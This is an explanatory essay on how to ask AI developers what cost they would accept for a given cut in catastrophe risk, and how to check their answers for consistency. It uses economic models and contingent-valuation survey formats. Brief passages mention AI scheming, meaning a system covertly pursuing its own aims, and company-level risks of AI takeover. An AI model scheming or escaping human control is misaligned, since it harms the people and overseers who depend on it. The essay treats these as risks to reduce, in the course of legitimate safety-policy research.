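# What AI developers would pay for lower risk: how to ask, and how to test whether the answers are consistent across costs

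## What does it mean for an AI developer to pay for lower risk?

An AI developer pays for lower risk when it gives up money, computing power, time or product quality to make serious harm less likely. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, repeatedly decide whether to test a model for another month, tighten the security around it, or hold back its release. Any such action is a *safety measure*. The harms range from large cyberattacks to a permanent loss of human control over AI. In its filing for a stock market listing in October 2026, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. How much a developer would give up, and for how large a reduction in such a risk, is harder to find out.

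What a developer gives up for lower risk is easiest to see in computing power, or "compute", which means the specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among paying customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In the reference case, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. More compute for safety has to come from one of the other two shares. Taking it from customers gives them worse service but keeps model development on schedule, while taking it from capability research delays every later model.

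People in the field often call the extra cost the *safety tax* or *alignment tax*. EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines it as the extra cost of making AI aligned (acting as its makers intend) compared with unaligned AI. Alignment Forum contributors markovial and Dakara describe two extremes and expect the truth to lie between them. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its performance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) counts the tax in compute and lost time.

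Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the idea a mathematical form. A developer's level of safety, *s*, depends on the compute it spends on safety, *X*, and on the performance of its system, *p*:

*s* = *A* · *X*^α · *p*^(−θ)

Here *s* stands for the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, while *A* and α describe how productive safety spending is. The exponent θ measures the tax. A 1 percent rise in performance lowers safety by about θ percent unless the developer spends more on safety to compensate. Where customers refuse to buy an unsafe product, as they probably would with self-driving cars, θ may be close to zero or even negative. These terms describe what safety costs, not what a developer would be willing to pay for it.

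### Pricing a single measure

Suppose a measure costs 2% of a developer's annual research budget and lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 3.0% to 2.5%. The *baseline risk*, the probability of the harm without the measure, is 3.0%, and the *risk reduction* is 0.5 percentage points. Dividing the *cost*, 2% of budget, by the risk reduction gives a price of 4% of budget per percentage point. For scale, Anthropic reported $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and 2% of that is about $179 million.

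Whether the developer takes the measure depends on its preferences, which researchers can study in two ways. *Willingness to pay* is the highest cost the developer would accept for a given risk reduction. The *trade-off threshold* is the smallest risk reduction for which it would accept a given cost. Suppose the developer is indifferent to the measure above, so it would accept a cost of 2% of budget but refuse 2.1%. Then its willingness to pay for half a point is 2% of budget, its trade-off threshold for a cost of 2% is half a point, and its *implied price* is 4% of budget per point. A developer that would accept up to 3% for the same half point has an implied price of 6% per point, so it would readily take the measure at 4% per point.

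The implied price can change as the cost grows. A developer that has already given up a tenth of its budget may reasonably mind losing the next percent more than it minded losing the first, so a rising or falling price does not by itself make its answers inconsistent.

Percentage points matter here because relative reductions mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates this by noting that a 5% increase in heart attack deaths would be a far greater loss than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths. In our earlier example, the measure removes a sixth of the baseline risk. If the baseline were 0.30% instead of 3.0%, removing a sixth would lower the risk by only 0.05 points, and the same 2% of budget would come to 40% per point instead of 4%.

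Gan's model gives a less artificial example. It covers a "takeoff period" between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One rule for funding safety research reduces the services customers receive in that period by 11.5%. The rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting probability is lower. Dividing the lost services by the reduction in risk gives about 0.5% of services per percentage point in the first case and about 1% in the second. Both starting probabilities are assumptions, so these figures aren't real prices, but they show how two people willing to pay the same amount per point can disagree about a measure only because they disagree about the baseline.

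Koessler and colleagues note that the meaning of "baseline" is often unclear. It could be a world without current AI systems or one that already contains them, and it could include or exclude competitors' systems. A developer that expects a rival to release something dangerous anyway may conclude that its own restraint removes very little risk, and every developer could use this reasoning to excuse recklessness.

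### How a trade-off threshold differs from a risk limit

A *risk limit* is a maximum acceptable level of risk that applies regardless of the cost of meeting it. Koessler and colleagues call this a "risk threshold", which is easy to confuse with a trade-off threshold. Their examples come from older industries such as US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

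If the limit in the example is 2%, the measure is insufficient because it leaves the risk at 2.5%, and the developer is not allowed to go ahead, however cheap the measure is. If the limit is 2.7%, the developer must adopt this measure or something equally effective, even at a cost of 20% of its budget. Under a trade-off threshold, by contrast, the developer demands a larger risk reduction as the cost rises.

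Regulators can still take cost into account by choosing a laxer limit where risk is expensive to lower. Many industries also use two limits. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, the usual rule puts a vague price on risk by requiring it to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Operators must keep reducing it until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

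In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* floated a limit for AI of less than 1% existential risk per company per month, which it calls enormously high next to the aviation limit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out what a similar ceiling might cost. In one scenario, keeping to the ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Gan reports the two results separately. Dividing the loss by the reduction in risk would give the cost per unit of risk reduction under a limit that somebody else chose, not the amount a developer would volunteer to pay.

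*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) treats residual risk, the risk that remains once a measure is in place, as something that regulators, users and developers must decide whether to tolerate. It cites work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, who presented a training method as cutting the risk of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could think that reduction worth its cost and still find the remaining risk intolerable. Arguably, developers should not decide alone what is tolerable. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), the 166 participating experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds on their own. A trade-off threshold, by contrast, describes one decision-maker's preferences, so that decision-maker is the natural person to ask.

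### The safety-usefulness trade-off model

Buck Shlegeris describes a simple model of those preferences in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. In the model, a developer wants its AI to be useful and will sacrifice only so much usefulness for safety, so it adopts whichever measures give the most safety per unit of usefulness lost. Suppose three measures cost 1%, 4% and 15% of budget per percentage point of risk reduction. A developer with an implied price of 6% would adopt only the first two.

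Someone who wants more safety from this developer can improve the techniques, so that the measure priced at 15% per point comes down to 5% and the developer adopts it. They can also enlarge the safety budget, which means getting the developer to accept a higher price. What a larger budget covers ranges from routine safeguards, at the low end, to not training or not deploying a model whose risks the developer can't mitigate. According to the EA Forum, the researcher Paul Christiano had earlier made much the same distinction between reducing the alignment tax and finding ways to pay it.

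Better safety techniques may lower risk less than one would hope. When safety becomes easier to achieve, a developer may keep its old level of risk and use the gain to improve performance. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore whether a safety breakthrough always leads to safer systems.

Shlegeris gives the model two quite different readings. In one, the developer is reasonable but rushed. It shares the beliefs and values of the person who wants safety, but a competitor is perhaps a year behind, and the developer thinks being overtaken would be disastrous. It therefore weighs the danger from its own AI against the danger from other people's. If it measures both as the probability of the same catastrophe, it should trade them one for one, because the total risk would rise if it increased the danger from other people's AI by more than it reduced the danger from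 its own.

In the other reading, the developer has limited will. It cares much less about these risks, but people who do care have some leverage over it. For example, valuable employees might quit, so the company agrees to make changes up to some total cost, and the employees choose the ones they think reduce risk most. Willingness to pay then depends on the employees' bargaining power as well as on how dangerous anyone thinks the risks are. Either kind of developer could answer "4% of budget per point". But news that the competitor had fallen two years behind should increase the amount the rushed developer would pay, while it might not change the amount the reluctant developer would pay.

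The unit for measuring usefulness is also unsettled. One option Shlegeris suggests is the speed at which a developer progresses towards its goals. A safety measure might then reduce usefulness by as much as a 20% slowdown of all the developer's compute and labour would. The share of budget equivalent to a given loss of speed will differ between developers.

Shlegeris also argues that the model fails in an important class of cases. A developer may adopt safety measures because of pressure from regulators, the public, outside risk assessors or poorly informed staff. It then looks for the measures that satisfy those people at the least cost, which may not be the ones that lower risk the most. Suppose a developer spends 3% of its budget on a safeguard that inspectors can check and that removes 0.1 points of risk, but refuses to spend 1% on an obscure internal change that would remove 0.5 points.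 It has paid 30% of its budget per point for one measure and turned down another at 2% per point. These choices are not irrational if the developer wants the inspectors' approval, but no single exchange rate between cost and risk describes them.

A legal cap on total risk would make the model apply again, since the developer would then look for the cheapest real reductions. Shlegeris doubts that such a cap will work. He expects AI companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, which regulators would find insane if they believed it, so he thinks official assessments that show compliance will almost surely be wrong. He expects efficient trade-offs in some situations and not in others. This seems to me the most serious difficulty with the concept for anyone who asks developers what they would pay, because such a number may not always exist.

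### Whose willingness to pay?

A company has no opinions of its own, so researchers have to ask a person. They can ask an employee what trade-off they would personally accept, ask an employee to predict what the company would accept, or ask an executive who can make that decision what the company will accept.

An employee's own answer is a preference, based on their beliefs about the danger and how much they care about it. Most of the cost would fall on the company's budget rather than on their own. An employee's prediction of what the company would do can turn out right or wrong, and it may differ from their preference. An engineer might think that halving a risk is worth a six-month delay and also be fairly sure that management would allow only three weeks. An executive's answer is closest to a decision, but executives may adjust what they say with investors, regulators and rivals in mind.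 An average of the three kinds of answer would not describe what employees want, what they expect the company to do, or what executives would decide.

In 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to the AI Futures Project. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets Anthropic's listing documents as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as ruling out slowing down alone. These positions don't strictly conflict, because a person can favour a delay that binds every company and oppose one that binds only their own. A question about delay therefore has to specify whether it would apply to competitors too.

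### What the answers are for

People who design safety techniques want to know which ones a developer would adopt. If a company will pay at most 4% of its budget to remove one point of risk, a method that removes one point for 10% is of little practical use to it unless the method gets cheaper or the company becomes willing to pay more.

Planners need a rougher estimate of how much developers and governments would really give up for lower risk, because which plan is worth preparing depends on it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they require. The most demanding plan assumes ten years for safety work under strong international cooperation. Another relies on a leading company using a lead of two to nine months, and another on a small internal team with limited compute.

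If a measure costs more than developers would pay, that indicates to governments that developers won't adopt it voluntarily. To decide whom to subsidise, governments also need to know how much developers differ, because a ranking from most to least cautious would not be enough. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, subsidising a developer that believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do typically makes everyone safer, while subsidising one that believes it is only somewhat harder often does the opposite.

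Stated trade-offs would also make existing spending targets more meaningful. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years, and a group of prominent researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. The AI Futures Project suggests a minimum of 25% of compute for safety research. These targets set a cost without specifying how much it should reduce risk, and a risk cap of 1% per month doesn't specify a cost. To learn what a developer thinks a given risk reduction is worth, researchers have to include both the cost and the reduction in the same question.

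## What would consistent answers look like?

When a question specifies both a cost and a risk reduction, a researcher can repeat it at several costs and check whether the answers are consistent. The benchmark is the set of answers that a developer with one stable set of preferences would give. Economists usually base such benchmarks on *expected utility*, in which a decision-maker assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights that value by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total.

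Let *B* be the developer's budget and *u*(*B*) the value it gets from having that budget to spend. Let *K* be the value it would lose in a catastrophe, including any harm to other people that it cares about. The baseline risk is *p*, and a safety measure costs *c* and lowers the risk by *r*. Without the measure, the developer's expected value is *u*(*B*) − *pK*. With it, the expected value is *u*(*B* − *c*) − (*p* − *r*)*K*. The developer accepts when the second is at least as large as the first, which simplifies to:

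*r* · *K* ≥ *u*(*B*) − *u*(*B* − *c*)

The left side is the expected harm avoided, and the right side is the value of what the money would otherwise have bought. Dividing the right side by *K* gives the trade-off threshold. The baseline risk drops out because money is equally useful before and after a catastrophe in this formula. This simplification makes little difference while *p* is small.

For a small cost, the right side is close to *c* times the value of one extra dollar, so doubling the cost roughly doubles the threshold. For a large cost, the threshold rises faster than the cost, because a sensible developer cuts its least useful projects first and each further dollar comes out of something more valuable.

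### Two respondents

A common choice for *u* is the logarithm, under which every halving of the budget is equally bad. The right side then becomes −ln(1 − *c*/*B*). If a developer states a threshold of 0.1 percentage points for a measure that costs 1% of its budget, *K* is 0.01005 divided by 0.001, or about 10. A catastrophe is then as bad for this developer as losing all but about one part in 23,000 of its budget. This answer also determines the developer's threshold at every other cost, which must be about 0.51 points at 5% of budget and 2.2 points at 20%. Between costs of 1% and 20%, the implied price falls only slightly, from 10% of budget per point to 9%.

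The exact shape of *u* makes little difference over this range. The table compares the logarithm with a straight line, where every dollar matters equally, and with a steeper curve, where each halving of the budget lowers *u* twice as much as the one before. The last column shows a respondent whose thresholds rise much more slowly.

| Cost (share of budget) | Straight line | Logarithm | Steeper curve | Second respondent |
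|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 points | 0.10 points | 0.10 points | 0.1 points |
| 5% | 0.50 points | 0.51 points | 0.52 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 2.2 points | 2.5 points | 0.4 points |

The second respondent would accept a measure that costs 20% of budget and removes 0.4 points of risk. But if offered twenty measures one at a time, each costing 1% and removing 0.09 points, the same respondent would refuse them all, because each falls just short of the 0.1-point threshold. Together the twenty would cost the same 20% and, if their effects add, remove 1.8 points, more than four times as much as the accepted measure. Even if the effects overlap, so that each measure removes 3% of the remaining risk, starting from a baseline of 3.0%, the twenty would remove almost 1.4 points.

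The developer with log utility also refuses each of the twenty small measures. It wants 0.10 points for the first percent of its budget and 0.12 for the twentieth, because by then it is giving up better projects. But it refuses the package too, since the package removes 1.8 points and it wants 2.2 for 20% of its budget. The second respondent would refuse every measure separately but accept the package. A salesperson could exploit this by bundling twenty measures that each remove 0.02 points, a fifth of what the respondent demands from a single measure, into one programme that just meets the 0.4-point threshold.

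For these answers to reflect real preferences, the first percent of the budget would have to matter as much as the next four percent together, and half as much as the last fifteen percent. The developer would then be cutting its most valuable spending first, which is hard to believe of any company. A psychological explanation seems more likely, but a researcher should first rule out several legitimate reasons for the price to change.

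### When the implied price may change

Budgets can be much less flexible than the logarithm implies, because developers have salaries to pay and contracts to honour. Gan notes that one leading lab, Anthropic, buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before use. Such a company might be able to redirect 5% of its budget this year but not 20%, whatever risk reduction was on offer. The question should therefore give the period over which the cost falls and have every respondent start from the same untouched budget. Otherwise someone who has already mentally spent 5% will treat the 20% question as a question about 25%. Budget limits raise the threshold at large costs, so they can't explain the second respondent's 0.4.

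A high baseline risk changes the price in the other direction. Pratt and Zeckhauser's *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (1996) describes a "dead-anyway" effect, in which people who are already likely to die pay more for a given reduction in that risk because they probably won't live to spend the money. For a developer whose money becomes worthless in a catastrophe, the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − *p*. The correction is trivial at a baseline of 3%, but at 75% it lowers the log developer's threshold for a 20% cost from 2.2 points to just under 0.6.

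This could easily mislead a researcher. Suppose the survey pairs the 1% cost with a 3% baseline and the 20% cost with a 75% baseline. The log developer would answer 0.1 and a little under 0.6, which would look almost as erratic as the second respondent's answers. Using the same baseline at every cost removes the problem, because it scales all the thresholds by nearly the same factor.

*The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) objects that the effect depends on missing markets, because people who can buy annuities and life insurance can shift money between the futures in which they live and those in which they die. This objection has little force for a permanent loss of human control over AI, because no insurer would pay out afterward. For a large cyberattack that the company survives, the effect should be weak anyway, because money keeps most of its value. So every version of the question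 must also describe the same harm.

Fixed costs of adoption are the most plausible defence of the second respondent's answers. A new safeguard may need a legal review, new staff and changes to internal tools, whatever its stated price. If respondents add 3% of budget for this without saying so, the three costs become 4%, 8% and 23%. A log developer that states 0.1 points at the lowest cost would then state 0.20 at the middle one, as the second respondent does. That developer would also be right to refuse twenty separate small measures if each had its own set-up cost.

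But at the highest cost, this developer would state 0.64 points, well above 0.4. No other fixed cost would make the second respondent's answers consistent either, because a fixed cost adds the same amount to every cost and cancels out of the differences between them. The respondent's threshold rises by 0.025 points per extra percent of budget between costs of 1% and 5%, but by only 0.013 between 5% and 20%, when it should rise at least as fast as before. To keep fixed costs out of the answers, whoever writes the question can specify that the stated cost includes everything needed to adopt the measure.

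Rivals matter most when a measure would delay the developer. A short delay may cost it only some revenue, but a delay longer than its lead lets a competitor overtake it. The threshold can jump at that point, and if the competitor is more careless, part of the promised risk reduction is lost. In Gan's model, halving the share of compute that goes to capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by 4.1 months, so a developer could do this and stay ahead only if its lead were longer than that. A tester has to specify whether rivals must adopt the same measure, how far behind the nearest one is, and whether the stated reduction covers harm from anyone's AI or only from the developer's own.

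### How much should a developer give up?

Answers can be consistent without being sensible. A developer with a *K* ten times smaller would state thresholds of 1 point, 5.1 points and 22 points. Those answers are consistent, but they mean the developer would refuse to spend 1% of its budget to remove 0.9 points of catastrophe risk. Whether *K* is large enough is a separate question about the level of spending, which economists have tried to answer for society as a whole.

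The best-known attempt is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*, and who may die in a single AI catastrophe at the end of the period. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) · *β* · *V*, with *c* + *x* = *y*

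Here *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and *β* discounts it because it lies in the future. At the best level of spending, the value of one more dollar of consumption equals the value of the risk that the dollar would remove:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) · *β* · *V*

This is the earlier rule applied to the last dollar spent, with *βV* in place of *K*. Jones assumes that spending can remove only a fraction *φ* of the starting risk *δ*₀, with diminishing returns:

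*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀ · *e*^(−*αx*)

The parameter *α* describes how effective the spending is. Jones sets it by asking what fraction of the removable risk a full year's GDP would eliminate.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without safety spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 0% to 99% |
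| Value of remaining life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk is realised | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones uses the steeper utility curve from the earlier table, discounts the future by 1% a year, and gives future generations no weight. In the baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving weight to one future generation the size of today's raises the best amount to 29.5%. Across 10 million simulations without that weight, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. For the United States, 1% is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026).

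The baseline result looks too high on the paper's own assumptions. Spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, returns only about 40 cents. The March 2025 version of the model appears to calculate the fall in risk from ten years of spending but subtract only one year of lost consumption. Subtracting all ten years would bring the best baseline spending down to zero.

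The starting risk would then have to be 10%, instead of 1%, to produce 15.8% again. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. At 5%, the corrected calculation gives about 8% of GDP. Heavy spending may therefore still be right for people who put the risk at 5% or 10%, but the case for it at 1% is much weaker than the paper claims. The simulations have the same problem.

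Other work in this style also finds that very large sacrifices can be worthwhile. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025), concludes that a typical person would devote massive resources to preventing extinction and in some cases would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. But the answers depend heavily on the utility function. Jones (2025), in slides on whether to develop AI that greatly speeds up growth, finds that a person with log utility would accept a 33% chance that it kills everyone. With steeper curves, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less, though it climbs back to 25% if AI also cuts death rates in half. The same change of curve barely moved the thresholds in the first table, so a researcher can test whether answers are consistent without settling how steep the curve is, even though the right level depends on it.

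Societies also pay less than such models recommend. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's broad conclusion but compares it with American spending on asteroid defence. She roughly estimates that about $3 billion of spending reduced the probability of an asteroid wiping out the US population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. This is $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. The public may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may be unable to judge such small probabilities. Countries can also free-ride on each other's spending, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone.

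An AI company has even more reason to underspend than a country, because almost all the people it would protect are outsiders. A company that counts only its own losses will have a far smaller *K* than society does, so its answers could be consistent and still far too low.

### Safety's share of a lab's compute

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari questions whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, as Jones's model requires. Most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. Gan's model of frontier compute accounts for this by letting safety research draw compute away from capability research. In the model, a regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting how many services customers lose and not delaying any advance in capability by more than 12 months.

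The main case caps the loss of services during the takeoff period at 11.5%. Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of the compute behind them, so if customers' share of compute falls from 45% to *i*, they lose 1 − √(*i*/45%) of their services. At the cap, their share falls to 35.2%, capability research keeps its 50%, and safety's share grows from 5% to 14.8%. The 14.8% follows directly from the cap, which Gan assumes, so quoting it as the ideal share for safety would be a mistake.

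If the share stays constant, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The larger fall to 51%, mentioned earlier, comes from doing more of the safety work early. That plan starts with more than a third of compute on safety and returns to 5% halfway through. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less from early cuts because the models are weaker and the lab has less compute.

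Sacrifices for safety have diminishing returns in this model. Half of what the lab learns about safety requires no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If shares are constant and customers bear the sacrifice, giving up the first 11.5% of services removes 17 points of risk. Giving up the next 23% removes another 17, and the next 35% removes fewer than 10. An engineer who believes something similar may doubt that a measure costing 20% of budget could reduce risk twenty times as much as one costing 1%, and may answer about a smaller reduction than the one in the question without saying so. A survey should ask respondents to take the stated reduction as given, and perhaps check afterwards whether they did.

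The source of safety compute that requires the least sacrifice can also change as the total sacrifice grows. When the takeoff period ends, the lab no longer needs compute for capability research. If customers can use all of that compute, any delay in finishing is a large loss for them, and at the 11.5% cap the lab sacrifices less by taking safety compute from customer services in the meantime. If customers can't use more than their original 45%, delay matters little and capability research should contribute too. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after the period ends. Once the cap exceeds about 30% of services, taking additional safety compute from capability research requires less sacrifice, even if customers could use everything it frees. Two respondents asked to give up "20% of compute" might therefore have quite different sacrifices in mind unless the question specifies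 where the compute comes from.

All these results depend on judgments that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, including the 75% starting risk and a risk of 40% under a regime of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). Treating that 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the outset is Gan's own modelling choice. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. The lab in the model has no aims of its own and carries out whatever division of compute the regulator chooses, so the calculation leaves out how much the lab would have given up voluntarily.

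## In what ways can the question be asked?

To find out what a lab would give up voluntarily, a researcher has to put the trade-off to someone who works there, and the form of the question affects the answer. Economists have long faced this problem with things that nobody sells, such as clean air. They describe an improvement to people and ask what it is worth to them, a method they call *contingent valuation*. The question formats they use would all work with a scenario like this one:

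> Your company will soon release its most capable model. There is a 3.0% chance that within a year the model will enable a cyberattack that causes more than $10 billion in damage. A pre-release testing programme would lower that chance to 2.5%. The cost includes everything needed to run the programme and comes out of this year's research budget. Your competitors must run the same programme. Please answer for yourself, not for the company.

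Suppose an engineer at the company would, on reflection, support the programme at any cost up to 3% of the budget. Her implied price is then 6% of the budget per point, and a good question format should recover that figure.

### Asking for a number

The most direct format is an open question: "What is the highest cost, as a percentage of this year's research budget, at which the company should run the programme?" The engineer writes 3%, and the researcher divides it by 0.5 points to get 6% of the budget per point. The question mentions no amount that could bias the engineer's answer. But she has probably never put a price on half a point of catastrophe risk, and she may write a round number like 5% or leave the box empty. Zeros are especially hard to interpret. One person writes zero because the reduction seems worthless, and another because they object to pricing safety at all, so the researcher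 should ask for a reason.

The reverse question fixes the cost: "The programme would cost 2% of this year's research budget. What is the smallest fall in the risk, in percentage points, for which the company should run it?" The answer is the respondent's trade-off threshold. If her price per point is the same for slightly smaller reductions, she should write 0.33 points, since 2% divided by 0.33 is again about 6% per point. Rounding distorts the result more here because the researcher divides by her answer. If she writes 0.5 instead of 0.33, her implied price drops to 4% per point. Other respondents will write "10%" and mean a tenth of the existing risk, which is 0.3 points. The risk can't fall by more than 3.0 points, so the form needs a box for respondents who wouldn't spend 2% of the budget even to remove it entirely.

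Asking both questions also tests whether the answers are consistent. If the engineer says 3% is the highest cost she would accept for half a point, but asks for a full point when the cost is fixed at 3%, the cost she accepts per point has halved although the trade-off is the same.

A *payment card* makes the task easier by listing amounts, such as 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% of budget. The respondent circles the highest amount she thinks the company should pay. If she circles 2%, her willingness to pay is between 2% and 4%, and her implied price is between 4% and 8% per point. If she circles 16%, her answer gives only a minimum. The amounts on the card can also influence her answer.

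### Asking for a decision

Managers approve or reject proposals more often than they name a maximum price for them. A yes/no question resembles that decision, for example "The programme would cost 2% of this year's research budget. Should the company run it?" The researcher then asks again at 4% if the respondent said yes, or at 1% if the respondent said no. Each pair of answers gives a range for the most the respondent thinks the company should pay.

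| Answers | Willingness to pay for 0.5 points | Implied price per point |
|---|---|---|
| No at 2%, no at 1% | Below 1% of budget | Below 2% of budget |
| No at 2%, yes at 1% | From 1% to below 2% | From 2% to below 4% |
| Yes at 2%, no at 4% | From 2% to below 4% | From 4% to below 8% |
| Yes at 2%, yes at 4% | 4% or more | 8% or more |

The engineer says yes at 2% and no at 4%, so the engineer's willingness to pay lies between the two. To get an estimate for a whole group, the researcher varies the starting cost between respondents and estimates a curve *F*(*c*), the share of people whose willingness to pay is below *c*. The chance of a yes at 2% followed by a no at 4% is *F*(4%) − *F*(2%). The researcher writes down the probability of each respondent's answers in the same way, picks the curve that makes all the answers together most likely, and reads off the median, the cost that half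 the group would accept.

Yes/no questions require many respondents. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that estimates from yes/no surveys can shift just because of how prices happen to be assigned to questionnaires. If 50 people at AI companies answer and are split evenly among five starting costs, only ten see each one. If half of all staff would accept a given cost, the share of yeses among the ten people who see it will typically be off by about 16 percentage points.

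An engineer who has agreed to 2% and then gets a follow-up question about 4% may suspect that the researcher is haggling, and refuse for that reason. Partly because of this, many economists prefer to ask only one question. Zawojska (2018), in slides on these methods, calls the single yes/no question the perceived gold standard, though many other formats remain in use. It appeals to researchers because it can work like a vote. If respondents believe that a majority will decide whether the programme goes ahead at the stated cost, a false answer can only make the outcome they want less likely. Vossler and Holladay (2018) point out in *Alternative value elicitation formats in contingent valuation* that most of the theory about when people have reason to answer honestly concerns this format, while researchers often defend the others as more efficient. But a single yes from the engineer would show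 only that she would pay at least 2%.

Few AI employees would believe that a survey decides their company's testing budget, so the voting argument applies only weakly to them. Some will say yes because it is the agreeable answer or because they are unsure. Others may exaggerate in the hope of influencing policy. *Convergent validity in contingent valuation* (2016) describes a long dispute over which of these explains why people say they would pay more than they actually do.

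A *price list* asks for the same decision at a series of rising costs, such as 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 8% of budget, on one page. If the engineer accepts the first three for a half-point reduction in risk and refuses the rest, her implied price is between 6% and 8% per point. Economists use such lists to study attitudes to risk, and Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe a well-known one by Holt and Laury in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. Each of its ten rows offers a safer bet that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier bet that pays $3.85 or $0.10, and the chance of the higher prize rises by a tenth from row to row. Somebody who cares only about the average payoff switches from the safer bet to the riskier one at the fifth row, and a cautious person switches later. For the testing programme, a researcher could likewise keep the cost at 2% and raise the risk reduction from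 row to row to find the trade-off threshold.

Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that such lists are demanding and that the order and range of the rows may sway people. Some respondents also switch back and forth, and someone who accepts at 2%, refuses at 3% and accepts again at 4% has no single willingness to pay. A slider on which respondents mark one switching point is easier and prevents such answers, but the researcher can't see who was confused.

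### Choosing between programmes

In a *discrete choice experiment*, the respondent picks from several packages that differ in cost and in what they achieve:

| | Programme A | Programme B | No programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (share of research budget) | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| Risk after testing | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Each respondent sees perhaps a dozen such sets with different numbers. The researcher observes only which package they pick, and infers the trade-off from the pattern. The usual model gives every package a value:

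*V* = *β*ᵣ · *r* + *β*꜀ · *c*

Here *r* is the risk reduction in percentage points, *c* is the cost as a percentage of budget, and the two coefficients describe how much respondents care about each. People don't always pick the package with the highest *V*, because they make mistakes or have reasons the researcher can't see. So the model assumes that the probability of choosing a package is proportional to *e*^*V*. A computer then finds the coefficients that best fit the choices.

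Suppose the risk coefficient comes out at 1.2 and the cost coefficient at −0.2. Programme A has a value of 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2, Programme B has −0.4, and no programme has 0. The model then predicts that 42% of respondents choose A, 23% choose B and 35% choose neither. An extra point of risk reduction adds 1.2 to a package's value, and each extra percent of budget takes away 0.2, so the implied price is the risk coefficient divided by minus the cost coefficient:

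1.2 / 0.2 = 6% of budget per percentage point

As a check, if Programme A cost 3%, its value would be 0, the same as having no programme, so the engineer would be indifferent between the two.

Dividing by the cost coefficient can give a very unreliable price when respondents give little weight to cost, as those who always pick the package with the lowest risk do. If the data show only that the coefficient is between −0.38 and −0.02, the price could be anything from about 3% to 60% of budget per point. The formula also assumes the same price at every cost, so a researcher who wants to know whether the price changes with cost has to estimate a separate effect for each cost level.

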